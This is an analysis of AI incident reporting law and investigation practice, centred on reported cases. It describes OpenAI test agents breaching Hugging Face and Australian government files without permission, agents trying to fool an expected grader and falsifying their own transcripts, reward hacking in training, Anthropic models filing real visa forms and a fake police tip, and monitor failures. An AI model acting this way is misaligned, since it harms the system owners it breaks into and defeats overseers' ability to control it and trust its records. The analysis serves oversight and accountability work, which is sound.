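The OECD cannot require anyone to report AI incidents, but its definition of one matters because databases and governments borrow from it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare that definition with recent statutes in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and note that none of the statutes defines "incident" in general. Each defines a narrower event that a company must report.

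The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" in two separate duties. The term covers a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other incident on the list. Few incidents will fall under Article 73 until the postponed rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027.

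The other duty applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most powerful ones. Since August 2025, they have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident and the same 24-hour rule, but shortens the ordinary limit to 72 hours. According to the National Law Review, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. A developer may therefore have to report before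 its investigation is finished.

| Definition | Must harm have happened? | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | Yes | None | Not a law |
| EU AI Act, serious incident in a high-risk system (Article 73) | Yes | 2, 10 or 15 days | Waiting for the high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Yes | Without undue delay | In force |
| California SB 53, critical safety incident | Yes, except for some deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | In force |
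| New York RAISE Act, critical safety incident | Yes, except for some deception | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The California and New York laws both require frontier developers of any size to report incidents. But California can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue for failing to report, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows. New York's penalties have the same revenue threshold.

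### What California's definition requires a developer to detect

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Technical safety research supplied the ideas behind two of them, loss of control and deception of the developer.

If someone steals, alters or accesses a frontier model's weights without permission, the developer must report it under this heading only if death or bodily injury results. The developer may detect the theft through security measures such as access logs, but these won't show the injury because the thief runs the stolen copy on other machines. The developer would have to learn of the injury and connect it to the stolen copy. A warning would be most useful just after the theft, before anyone is hurt, but the law does not require one at that point.

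Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts as a reportable incident. A disaster above the statute's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is easy to notice, but establishing what the model contributed is much harder. After a chemical attack, for example, the developer would need to find the attacker's conversations and judge whether the model had given expert-level help. It would also need to check whether the same information was publicly available elsewhere, because SB 53 excludes that case. If the attacker ran a private copy of an open model, the developer would have no conversations to examine.

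Under SB 53, loss of control must be reported if it causes death or bodily injury. An injury to one person, such as a broken arm, is enough, but $900 million of property damage alone is not. The law does not define loss of control. An agent that ignores a command to stop has plainly escaped control, but an agent that gives itself extra access rights to finish its assigned task is a less clear case. To decide whether an incident was a loss of control, the developer needs a record of what the agent was allowed to do, what it did and whether anyone could have stopped it.

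Deception of the developer by a model is the only kind of incident that must be reported even if it causes no harm, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts deception during tests designed to provoke it, which is sensible because researchers would otherwise have to report their own experiments. Deception during an ordinary test of programming ability might still have to be reported, because such a test is not designed to provoke it.

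The deception provision is the hardest to apply. A developer can only report deception that its monitoring catches, so more skilful deception is less likely to be reported. The developer must also tell deception from error. An agent that claims to have run a test it never ran may have lied or confused its own records. Finally, the developer must decide whether a disaster has become materially more likely, and there is no standard way to measure that. More than half of the incidents in METR's catalogue involved deception, but a developer could probably argue that most of them did not reach this threshold.

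An earlier version of the bill covered more events, but an amendment limited some categories to those that result in harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files held by Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare scheme, and into three other systems. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts 84 days between the breach and the notice. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the privacy consequences were minor and that, as far as anyone could tell, the agent had not obtained citizens' personal data.

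The case would be hard to fit into any of the definitions above. Opening a file does not injure anyone or disrupt anything, so the OECD's definition would apply only if the agent had violated somebody's rights, for instance by reading medical records. The EU's definition may not apply for the same reason. Even if it did, Article 73 would require a report only if the agent was part of a high-risk system, and a report under the duty for general-purpose models would have gone to EU regulators in Brussels, not to the Australian government.

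The case also doesn't obviously meet California's definition. Nobody stole any weights, no one was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining ground is deception, but getting into a government website is not enough to meet it. The agent would have had to mislead OpenAI itself in a way that made a disaster materially more likely.

Suppose the breach had been reportable. If OpenAI learned of it on 31 August, mid-September was about 15 days later, just about within California's limit. If it learned on 1 August, mid-September was about 45 days later, past that limit. New York's 72-hour limit would have passed in either case.

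None of these limits would have helped between June and August, because OpenAI did not yet know about the breach. A developer that reads its logs once a year can report within 15 days of discovering an incident, but up to a year after it happened. To prevent such delays, the law would have to require developers to review their logs at fixed intervals, or start the deadline when a careful developer would have noticed the incident. The incident rules also do not require a developer to tell the owner of a system that its agent entered it, so Services Australia would have had to wait for a regulator to pass on the news.

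An urgent review followed in Australia, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One is to consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents to the authorities within set periods. The reports could cover improper behaviour by a model and cyber incidents involving autonomous agents, so the requirement would probably apply to a case like this one even without proof of harm.

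The government will also consider six duties for AI companies. They would have to:

- keep safety controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government promptly of incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish safety frameworks
- respond when standards and rules change

Other recommendations concern criminal law. Officials will consider penalties for gross non-compliance and a new offence for developers whose models cause harm that they failed to take reasonable measures to prevent. To prove that offence, a prosecutor would need much the same technical evidence as a claimant in negligence.

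Accepting a recommendation to consider a law does not commit the government to passing one. Albanese's promise of a new AI safety regulator is firmer, and he said work on the recommendations had already begun.

### What near misses can show

Most policy definitions of an incident require harm, because governments want to prevent harm and because it gives companies a fairly clear test. Technical researchers learn most from events that did no harm, because there are many more of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, therefore includes near misses in its working definition.

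Suppose, for illustration, that agents escape from their test environments 200 times a year across the industry, and that one escape in 400 injures somebody. A law that required reports only of escapes that caused harm would produce about one report every two years, while a law that also covered near misses would produce 200 a year. If developers then adopted a safeguard that halved escapes, officials could see the improvement within months under the broader law, but they would need decades to be sure of it from injuries alone.

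The comparison assumes that harmless escapes resemble harmful ones, but they may not. An agent that gets out of a badly configured test by accident differs from one that works hard to escape. A fall in harmless escapes could therefore be falsely reassuring. Unlike a simple count, reports that describe how each escape happened would help officials tell accidental escapes from determined ones.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. California's form already has a question about whether an incident involved internal use, but the incident must first meet the statutory definition. State officials said even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

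The brief also recommends that legislators specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it. Without tracing, a company that finds someone else's agent in its systems may not know whom to contact. After an incident, developers would have to plan repairs, and officials would check that developers made them and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

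Public databases already collect near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, and it publishes a leaderboard to encourage submissions. But its editors depend on news stories and volunteers, who seldom hear about an escape that a company contained on its own servers. Regulators have access to this kind of information, but they define incidents more narrowly.

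Even a complete collection of reports would need a common way of sorting them. One taxonomy, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, classifies incidents by cause. It records what the system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong technically, and editors can mark each label as known or only potential. A taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research group, classifies incidents by harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The AI Incident Database uses both, along with two from MIT, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

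Sidhu and colleagues consider competing taxonomies less of a problem than competing definitions. A database can classify the same event by both its cause and its harm. But a definition determines what a company must do, so incompatible definitions in two jurisdictions create trouble for a company that operates in both.

How to count incidents is also unsettled. The Medicare agent entered four systems, which could be one incident or four. If the same fault appears in a thousand copies of a model, a regulator could count a thousand incidents or one, and that choice would change how serious the problem appears. The European Commission's draft form has a field for when an incident ended, but it doesn't specify whether that means when the developer fixed the system or when the harm stopped.

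### Objections to wider reporting

The most common objection to requiring near-miss reports is that there would be too many. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a year and one in 10,000 produces a near miss. At two hours each, the resulting 1,000 reports would occupy about one full-time official. But if the definition also covers every action that a safeguard routinely blocks, and one task in 100 involves such an action, the developer must file 100,000 reports, which would occupy about 100 officials. The burden therefore depends mainly on how minor an event can be and still legally count as a near miss. A legislature could require full reports of serious near misses and a monthly count of the rest.

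Monthly counts would be incomplete if they came only from automated monitors. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. More sensitive monitors would catch more incidents but also raise more false alarms, and staff start to ignore alarms when too many are false.

Confidentiality is a stronger reason not to publish incident reports than not to file them. A useful report on a near miss explains how an agent got past a safeguard, which could also help an attacker. It may contain trade secrets or users' private conversations, and researchers have shown that people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. California exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, according to the text of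 the law on Counsel Stack. But there are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to teach the others much may also reveal which company it describes.

The hardest objection to answer is that a company may incriminate itself by reporting. In a candid report, it discloses what failed, when it found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that this would be as valuable to a claimant or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. California exempts the reports from public records requests, but that alone does not stop an injured person from demanding the company's own copy in a lawsuit. The developer therefore has a reason to write as little as possible, much as it may have a reason not to test. SB 53 makes this easy because it requires only the date, a "short and plain statement" of the event,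 the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. In 2024, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* similarly proposed protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested that developers pay a kind of bond when they join and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith.

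If the safe harbour covers the incident itself, a company could avoid paying for serious harm by reporting it promptly. A narrower rule would keep the report, including the company's explanation of the failure, out of court, but claimants could still get the underlying logs. It would reduce fines only for companies that met the reporting deadline. Withholding the report from claimants seems reasonable for near misses, where nobody has suffered a loss, but it is harder to justify after a death.

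Wider reporting rules would still miss many systems if they applied only to frontier developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a threshold based on computing power is a poor guide to an agent's risk, which depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where it is deployed. They cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm. Because the developer of an open model cannot observe how others use it, they want firms that deploy models to report incidents too.

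### Federal steps in October 2026

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in the Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the United States had no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour in mid-September. Other rules covered some cases. A company with listed shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data. But a company that found alarming behaviour in a test might have no clear duty to tell the public if no data leaked, investors were unaffected and no customer was injured.

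About three weeks later, Anthropic disclosed several cases of roughly this kind. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Anthropic's models filed 20 visa applications in all. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, a spokesman said that every application was incomplete and that the department processed none of them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts 19 of the applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026, but Hoefer's account suggests that all of them came in 2026.

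In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter stopped it before any detective saw it. The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. If SB 53 had applied, those nine days would have been well within its reporting limit.

Anthropic found most of these cases by searching for them, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. In July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and it later extended the search to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet.

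The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's announcement the same day, 9 October, by telling AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repetition. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Force said the process "is not optional" but named no penalty for companies that fail to comply, and a White House statement cannot by itself create the statutory duty that was missing in September. At its first formal meeting, a few days later, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

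NIST, NSA and CISA came closer to the near-miss rule that researchers want. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October, sets out ten voluntary practices. It defines "control incidents" as significant actions that nobody instructed an AI agent to take and that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task. The definition does not require harm to anybody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident.

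The visa applications seem to fit the definition of a control incident, and the Medicare breach probably does too. The practices also call on developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, and to share timelines and transcripts with that party's investigators. After making any report the law requires, developers can voluntarily send information on incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA.

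The definition excludes actions that result from an attacker's instructions, such as a command hidden in a web page that the agent reads. Researchers have good reason to make this distinction, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions needs a different fix from one that exceeds its task unprompted. The distinction works less well for deciding what to report, because a developer may not know in the first few days whether somebody planted an instruction. In the TechRadar article, a security company executive objects that the exclusion leaves a blind spot for the organisations that agents break into, which suffer the same damage whether or not an attacker gave the instructions.

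NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response and may add a section on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Voluntary practices can still matter in court. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that they will become a benchmark for reasonable care. The article notes that the practices do not mention legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. It advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, to keep that protection. That may be prudent, but lawyers protecting an investigation will be reluctant to send its findings to the agencies or the victims.

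Federal rules could also replace part of California's. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The October practices probably do not qualify, because they are voluntary. Rules that come out of Michael's process might qualify if they are written and set firm deadlines.

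## The investigation of the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI resumed a series of security tests on two of its models. By 13 July, about 700 of the AI agents in those tests had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, and the company did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Three outside safety researchers then went to OpenAI's offices to investigate.

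### What happened

The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without open internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. Agents given such tasks kept looking for other ways to pass, and on 8 July one of them found a place where it could leave messages for the others. Within three hours of its first request for ideas, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages.

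The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret codes that were supposed to prove success, and submitting them would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also read their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI used no such grader, but the agents spent days trying to deceive the one they expected, and they searched Hugging Face partly for clues about how it worked.

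On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. The next day the agents got into the company's systems, and hundreds of them left other projects to join. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

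Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI started a separate investigation after an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. When OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, the two companies realised they might be investigating the same event.

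### The outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. They took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 of free credit to run its models. They spent six days on site over three visits.

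| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Little with confidence, because they did not know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | About 285, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity | How agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the relevant activity | How the large joint projects developed, and that some agents had falsified parts of their own records |

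The investigation could have ended after the second visit, and the investigators would then have relied on the transcripts without knowing that agents had tampered with some of them.

The investigators tested whether the final set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93 and traced another six to an agent or its script.

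Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), too much for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. Sol explained each example it found and rated its importance from one to five. Other copies of Sol read and summarised the highest-rated examples and some random ones. The investigators then checked what they could by hand.

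GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents were copies of it, and about 95% of an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

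The investigators' main finding is that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. To study motive, the investigators had Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or in other agents' transcripts. When required to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Only 21 of the 100 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

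Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and gave up the idea when a second agent objected. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did so. (All of this describes what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not be the real cause of what they did.)

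### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It covers May to late July and deals with security, training and repairs as well as the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication, and their job did not include checking its claims.

The two reports describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions. Early press coverage gave the same explanation, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues think most agents were more interested in learning how to fool the grader than in finding the solutions. The reports differ mainly in emphasis, since nearly all of the 100 agents showed both interests.

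The difference still affects what OpenAI should fix. Keeping the solutions offline would remove the temptation for an agent that wants answers, while an agent worried about an imaginary grader might only need to be told how the grading works. The forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a more serious version of the same problem. A simple filter against destructive commands should be enough to stop a model that deletes its monitoring code out of confusion, but a model that means to escape monitoring will get round the filter. The agents in July were confused about the grader, but many understood that they had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems. Explaining the grading might therefore have prevented this attack without making the agents any less willing to attack someone else.

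The reports also differ on tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent made the record show a false result. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI had not observed those cases. A court using the transcripts as evidence would need to know which record was reliable.

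OpenAI traces the causes back to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the agent for this. OpenAI found that such cheating increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. It had also trained the research model to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. In rare cases, agents had learned to cooperate through channels OpenAI had not provided.

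This explanation is plausible, but so far only OpenAI's own account supports it. The scope of the independent investigation did not include how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some of the context about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

### What a court could take from the reports

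OpenAI's report contains most of the evidence on foreseeability. It lists these events before the attack:

- On 12 and 13 May, agents in training left notes for one another on an internal service. One agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file.
- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. At around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board.
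- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call decided that they did not have to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity made the internal service crash. Staff discovered the next day that somebody had taken administrator control of it, and they repaired the weakness they had found.
- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted the tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. It should be enough for a claimant to show that OpenAI could expect agents to leave the test environment and misuse other people's systems, and by July some agents had done both. The claimant would not have to show that OpenAI expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

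OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. This is a weak defence in a negligence case, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. A better defence is that the warnings look clearer in hindsight. A large company's monitoring tools raise many alerts. A jury that hears about these five events should also hear how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

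To prove a breach, a claimant would have to name a precaution. One candidate is to leave out the tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI counted 198 of these among the 898 tasks, or 22%, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The remaining 700 tasks made up 7%. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than a solved one:

(93% / 198) / (7% / 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

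This does not prove that removing those tasks would have prevented the attack, because agents with hard tasks also worked longer, and OpenAI found that working longer made an agent more likely to join the message board. OpenAI could also argue that the benchmark is more useful with its hardest tasks, since the next model might solve them. But it could have run those tasks separately, with closer supervision.

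Monitoring is probably the claimant's best example. OpenAI already had a system in which a second model reviews an agent's risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that this system would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run it tested. Agents were also more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI had a reason to remove restrictions that would have hidden the models' full hacking ability, but that reason does not extend to a reviewer that blocks only attacks on systems outside the test.

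OpenAI admits that its agents broke into Hugging Face, so no one has to prove it. The harder question of causation is whether a particular precaution would have stopped them. The experiments are useful evidence on this, but OpenAI designed and ran them itself.

A court would also treat the two reports differently. A claimant can usually use a company's published statements against it, so OpenAI's report would be easy to introduce. The investigators would probably have to testify in person, and a judge would ask whether their methods were reliable, as in the case against Kia. They could defend their estimate of how complete the data was, because they explain the test and somebody else could repeat it. The percentages on motive would be harder to defend, because they come from a model whose work the investigators had not fully checked. The original transcripts would be better evidence, if the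 claimant can get them and find an expert with time to read them.

Claimants may never see some of the findings. OpenAI says it hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers, and companies often claim legal privilege over work done for that purpose.

A regulator would also find large gaps in the investigation. Wijk and colleagues were not asked whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the agents had penetrated other systems, or whether the planned repairs would work. OpenAI chose the period under investigation. Their findings are therefore most extensive for one week in July, but whether OpenAI took reasonable care depends mainly on the two months before it.

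### The legal aftermath

California's officials considered the breach below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Nobody was injured, and no one has suggested damage near $1 billion. The remaining ground for reporting under SB 53 was deception of the developer. Agents did try to falsify their records, and the exemption for tests designed to provoke deception would not obviously apply, because ExploitGym is not designed to do that. But both reports found that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader and seldom tried to fool people, which makes it harder to argue that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

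OpenAI did notify EU authorities. Notifying them does not amount to admitting that the breach was a "serious incident" under the AI Act.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's part in the breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but its investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. Unlike the three researchers, who could only ask for documents, the FTC and congressional committees can demand them under threat of legal action.

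Hugging Face indicated it would not sue, and Nvidia has since agreed to buy it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, then sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it was important for somebody to sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and to order changes to what it calls unsafe development practices. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

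The claim rests on California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on California's new rule against blaming an AI system's autonomy. That rule does not show that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing.

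Knowledge may be the hardest part of the case. Judging by the headline of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its AI was out of control before the breach. The events of May and June support the claim that OpenAI staff knew what such agents could do, but they do not show that anybody knew about the attack while it was happening. Negligence does not require actual knowledge, so the warnings would count for more in a negligence case.

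#### Can a group that was not hacked sue?

LASST says that, as far as it knows, no autonomous agent has ever hacked it. The computer crime statute gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the affected system or data, so Hugging Face would have been the natural claimant. LASST therefore sues under California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that break other laws. A private claimant under that law must have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice.

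LASST claims a loss of its own time and money. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST says in its complaint that it had to put aside some of its usual work to explain the breach and its dangers to officials, other organisations and the public.

The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The court held that an organisation can sue if it spends resources countering a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided it would have spent them even without the lawsuit. Federal courts are stricter. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a group cannot "spend its way" into the right to sue.

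So a group that was not hacked itself can sue in California, at least in principle. OpenAI will presumably answer that LASST normally explains the dangers of new technology to the public, so the breach diverted none of its resources. LASST will need records of the work it postponed or gave up.

Even if LASST has the right to sue, it would have to convince the court that an order is still necessary. OpenAI shut down the research model in July, which helps OpenAI's case, but LASST can point to later disclosures that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites. If the case reaches discovery, LASST could obtain the internal records from May and June, which the outside investigators did not examine in depth.

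### What a better investigation would need

METR had described a fuller kind of investigation before it went to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log serious misbehaviour by their agents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst cases. The researchers would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes would address its cause. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months.

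Such researchers would need to run the models involved. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI had stopped using the model on 25 July and locked away its weights, which was a sensible way to contain the model and also preserved the best evidence. An investigator with a secure copy could put the model in the same situation a thousand times, with and without the impossible tasks, and count how often it attacked somebody. METR also proposes retraining models without certain parts of the training data, to see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining would be expensive, but it would test OpenAI's explanation much better than searching old transcripts.

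*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agents used, and give them to investigators on request. GovAI would put a list of such records into law.

The July transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the investigators reconstructed the times from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. In their tests the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Most transcripts also had gaps. A legal duty to "keep logs" would not have fixed the missing times or the gaps, and it would not have prevented the false entries. To prevent those, the developer needs a record that the agents cannot access and that shows both what the computer did and what the agent appeared to order.

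It was also difficult to work out which agent had done what. The agents chose their own names, and impersonation became such a problem that they invented a way to sign their messages. One coordinating agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that started with this coordinator. Which agent gave the orders might not matter to a court here, because all of these agents were OpenAI's, but it would matter a great deal if the coordinator and the agents that did the damage belonged to different companies.

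Victims have the more basic problem of finding out whose agent attacked them. Hugging Face could see that it was under attack, but the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies compared evidence. GovAI's proposal for tracing agents would help such victims, and Matias and Zhang's proposal for reports from companies that deploy models would help when the agent runs on an open model.

Finally, somebody has to check the repairs. OpenAI promises stronger security, closer monitoring of its models' reasoning, better training against misbehaviour and a central incident team. It had already made repairs on 5 and 6 July, but the agents found another way out within days. Staff had fixed the software weakness but not dealt with the agents' cooperation or their reasons for cheating. The official checks that GovAI recommends would have helped in July only if officials had also asked whether the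 repairs addressed the right problem.

### How aviation does it

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Uber and Tesla crashes, also investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and does not need the airline's permission to do so. By law, its investigators can enter an accident site, inspect records and equipment, and subpoena documents and witnesses. A federal court can enforce the subpoenas. The operator must preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until the investigators take custody of them.

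The NTSB still depends on engineers from the airline and the manufacturer, whom it invites because they understand the aircraft best. The companies may not send lawyers or insurers, and the Board alone decides on the probable cause. At OpenAI the roles were almost reversed, because the company set the scope, handed over the records and could remove non-public information, while the outsiders supplied expertise.

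American law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a suit for damages over that accident. The Board's rules do allow the parties to use its investigators' factual reports. Its staff can testify about facts they observed, but can't give opinions on the cause. An injured passenger can therefore learn what the flight recorder contained, but has to hire an expert to argue that the airline was careless.

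If the same rule applied to AI, Hugging Face could use the transcripts and the order of events in a damages claim, but not the investigators' opinion about motive. This is a better compromise than keeping everything out of court, because injured people would still have the evidence. Companies would still not be entirely frank, since the facts are often what they most want to hide. A rule copied word for word would not affect LASST, which is asking for a court order rather than damages.

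An accurate account of how agents escaped from a test environment could help the next attacker, so investigators of AI accidents would be justified in redacting some details. The NTSB seldom has this difficulty. An independent board could decide what to leave out, instead of negotiating the wording with the company it is investigating.

Legislators would also have to decide which events deserve an investigation. In aviation, an accident generally involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, but operators must also report certain serious incidents that hurt nobody, such as a fire in flight. A definition that required injury would have excluded the Hugging Face breach.

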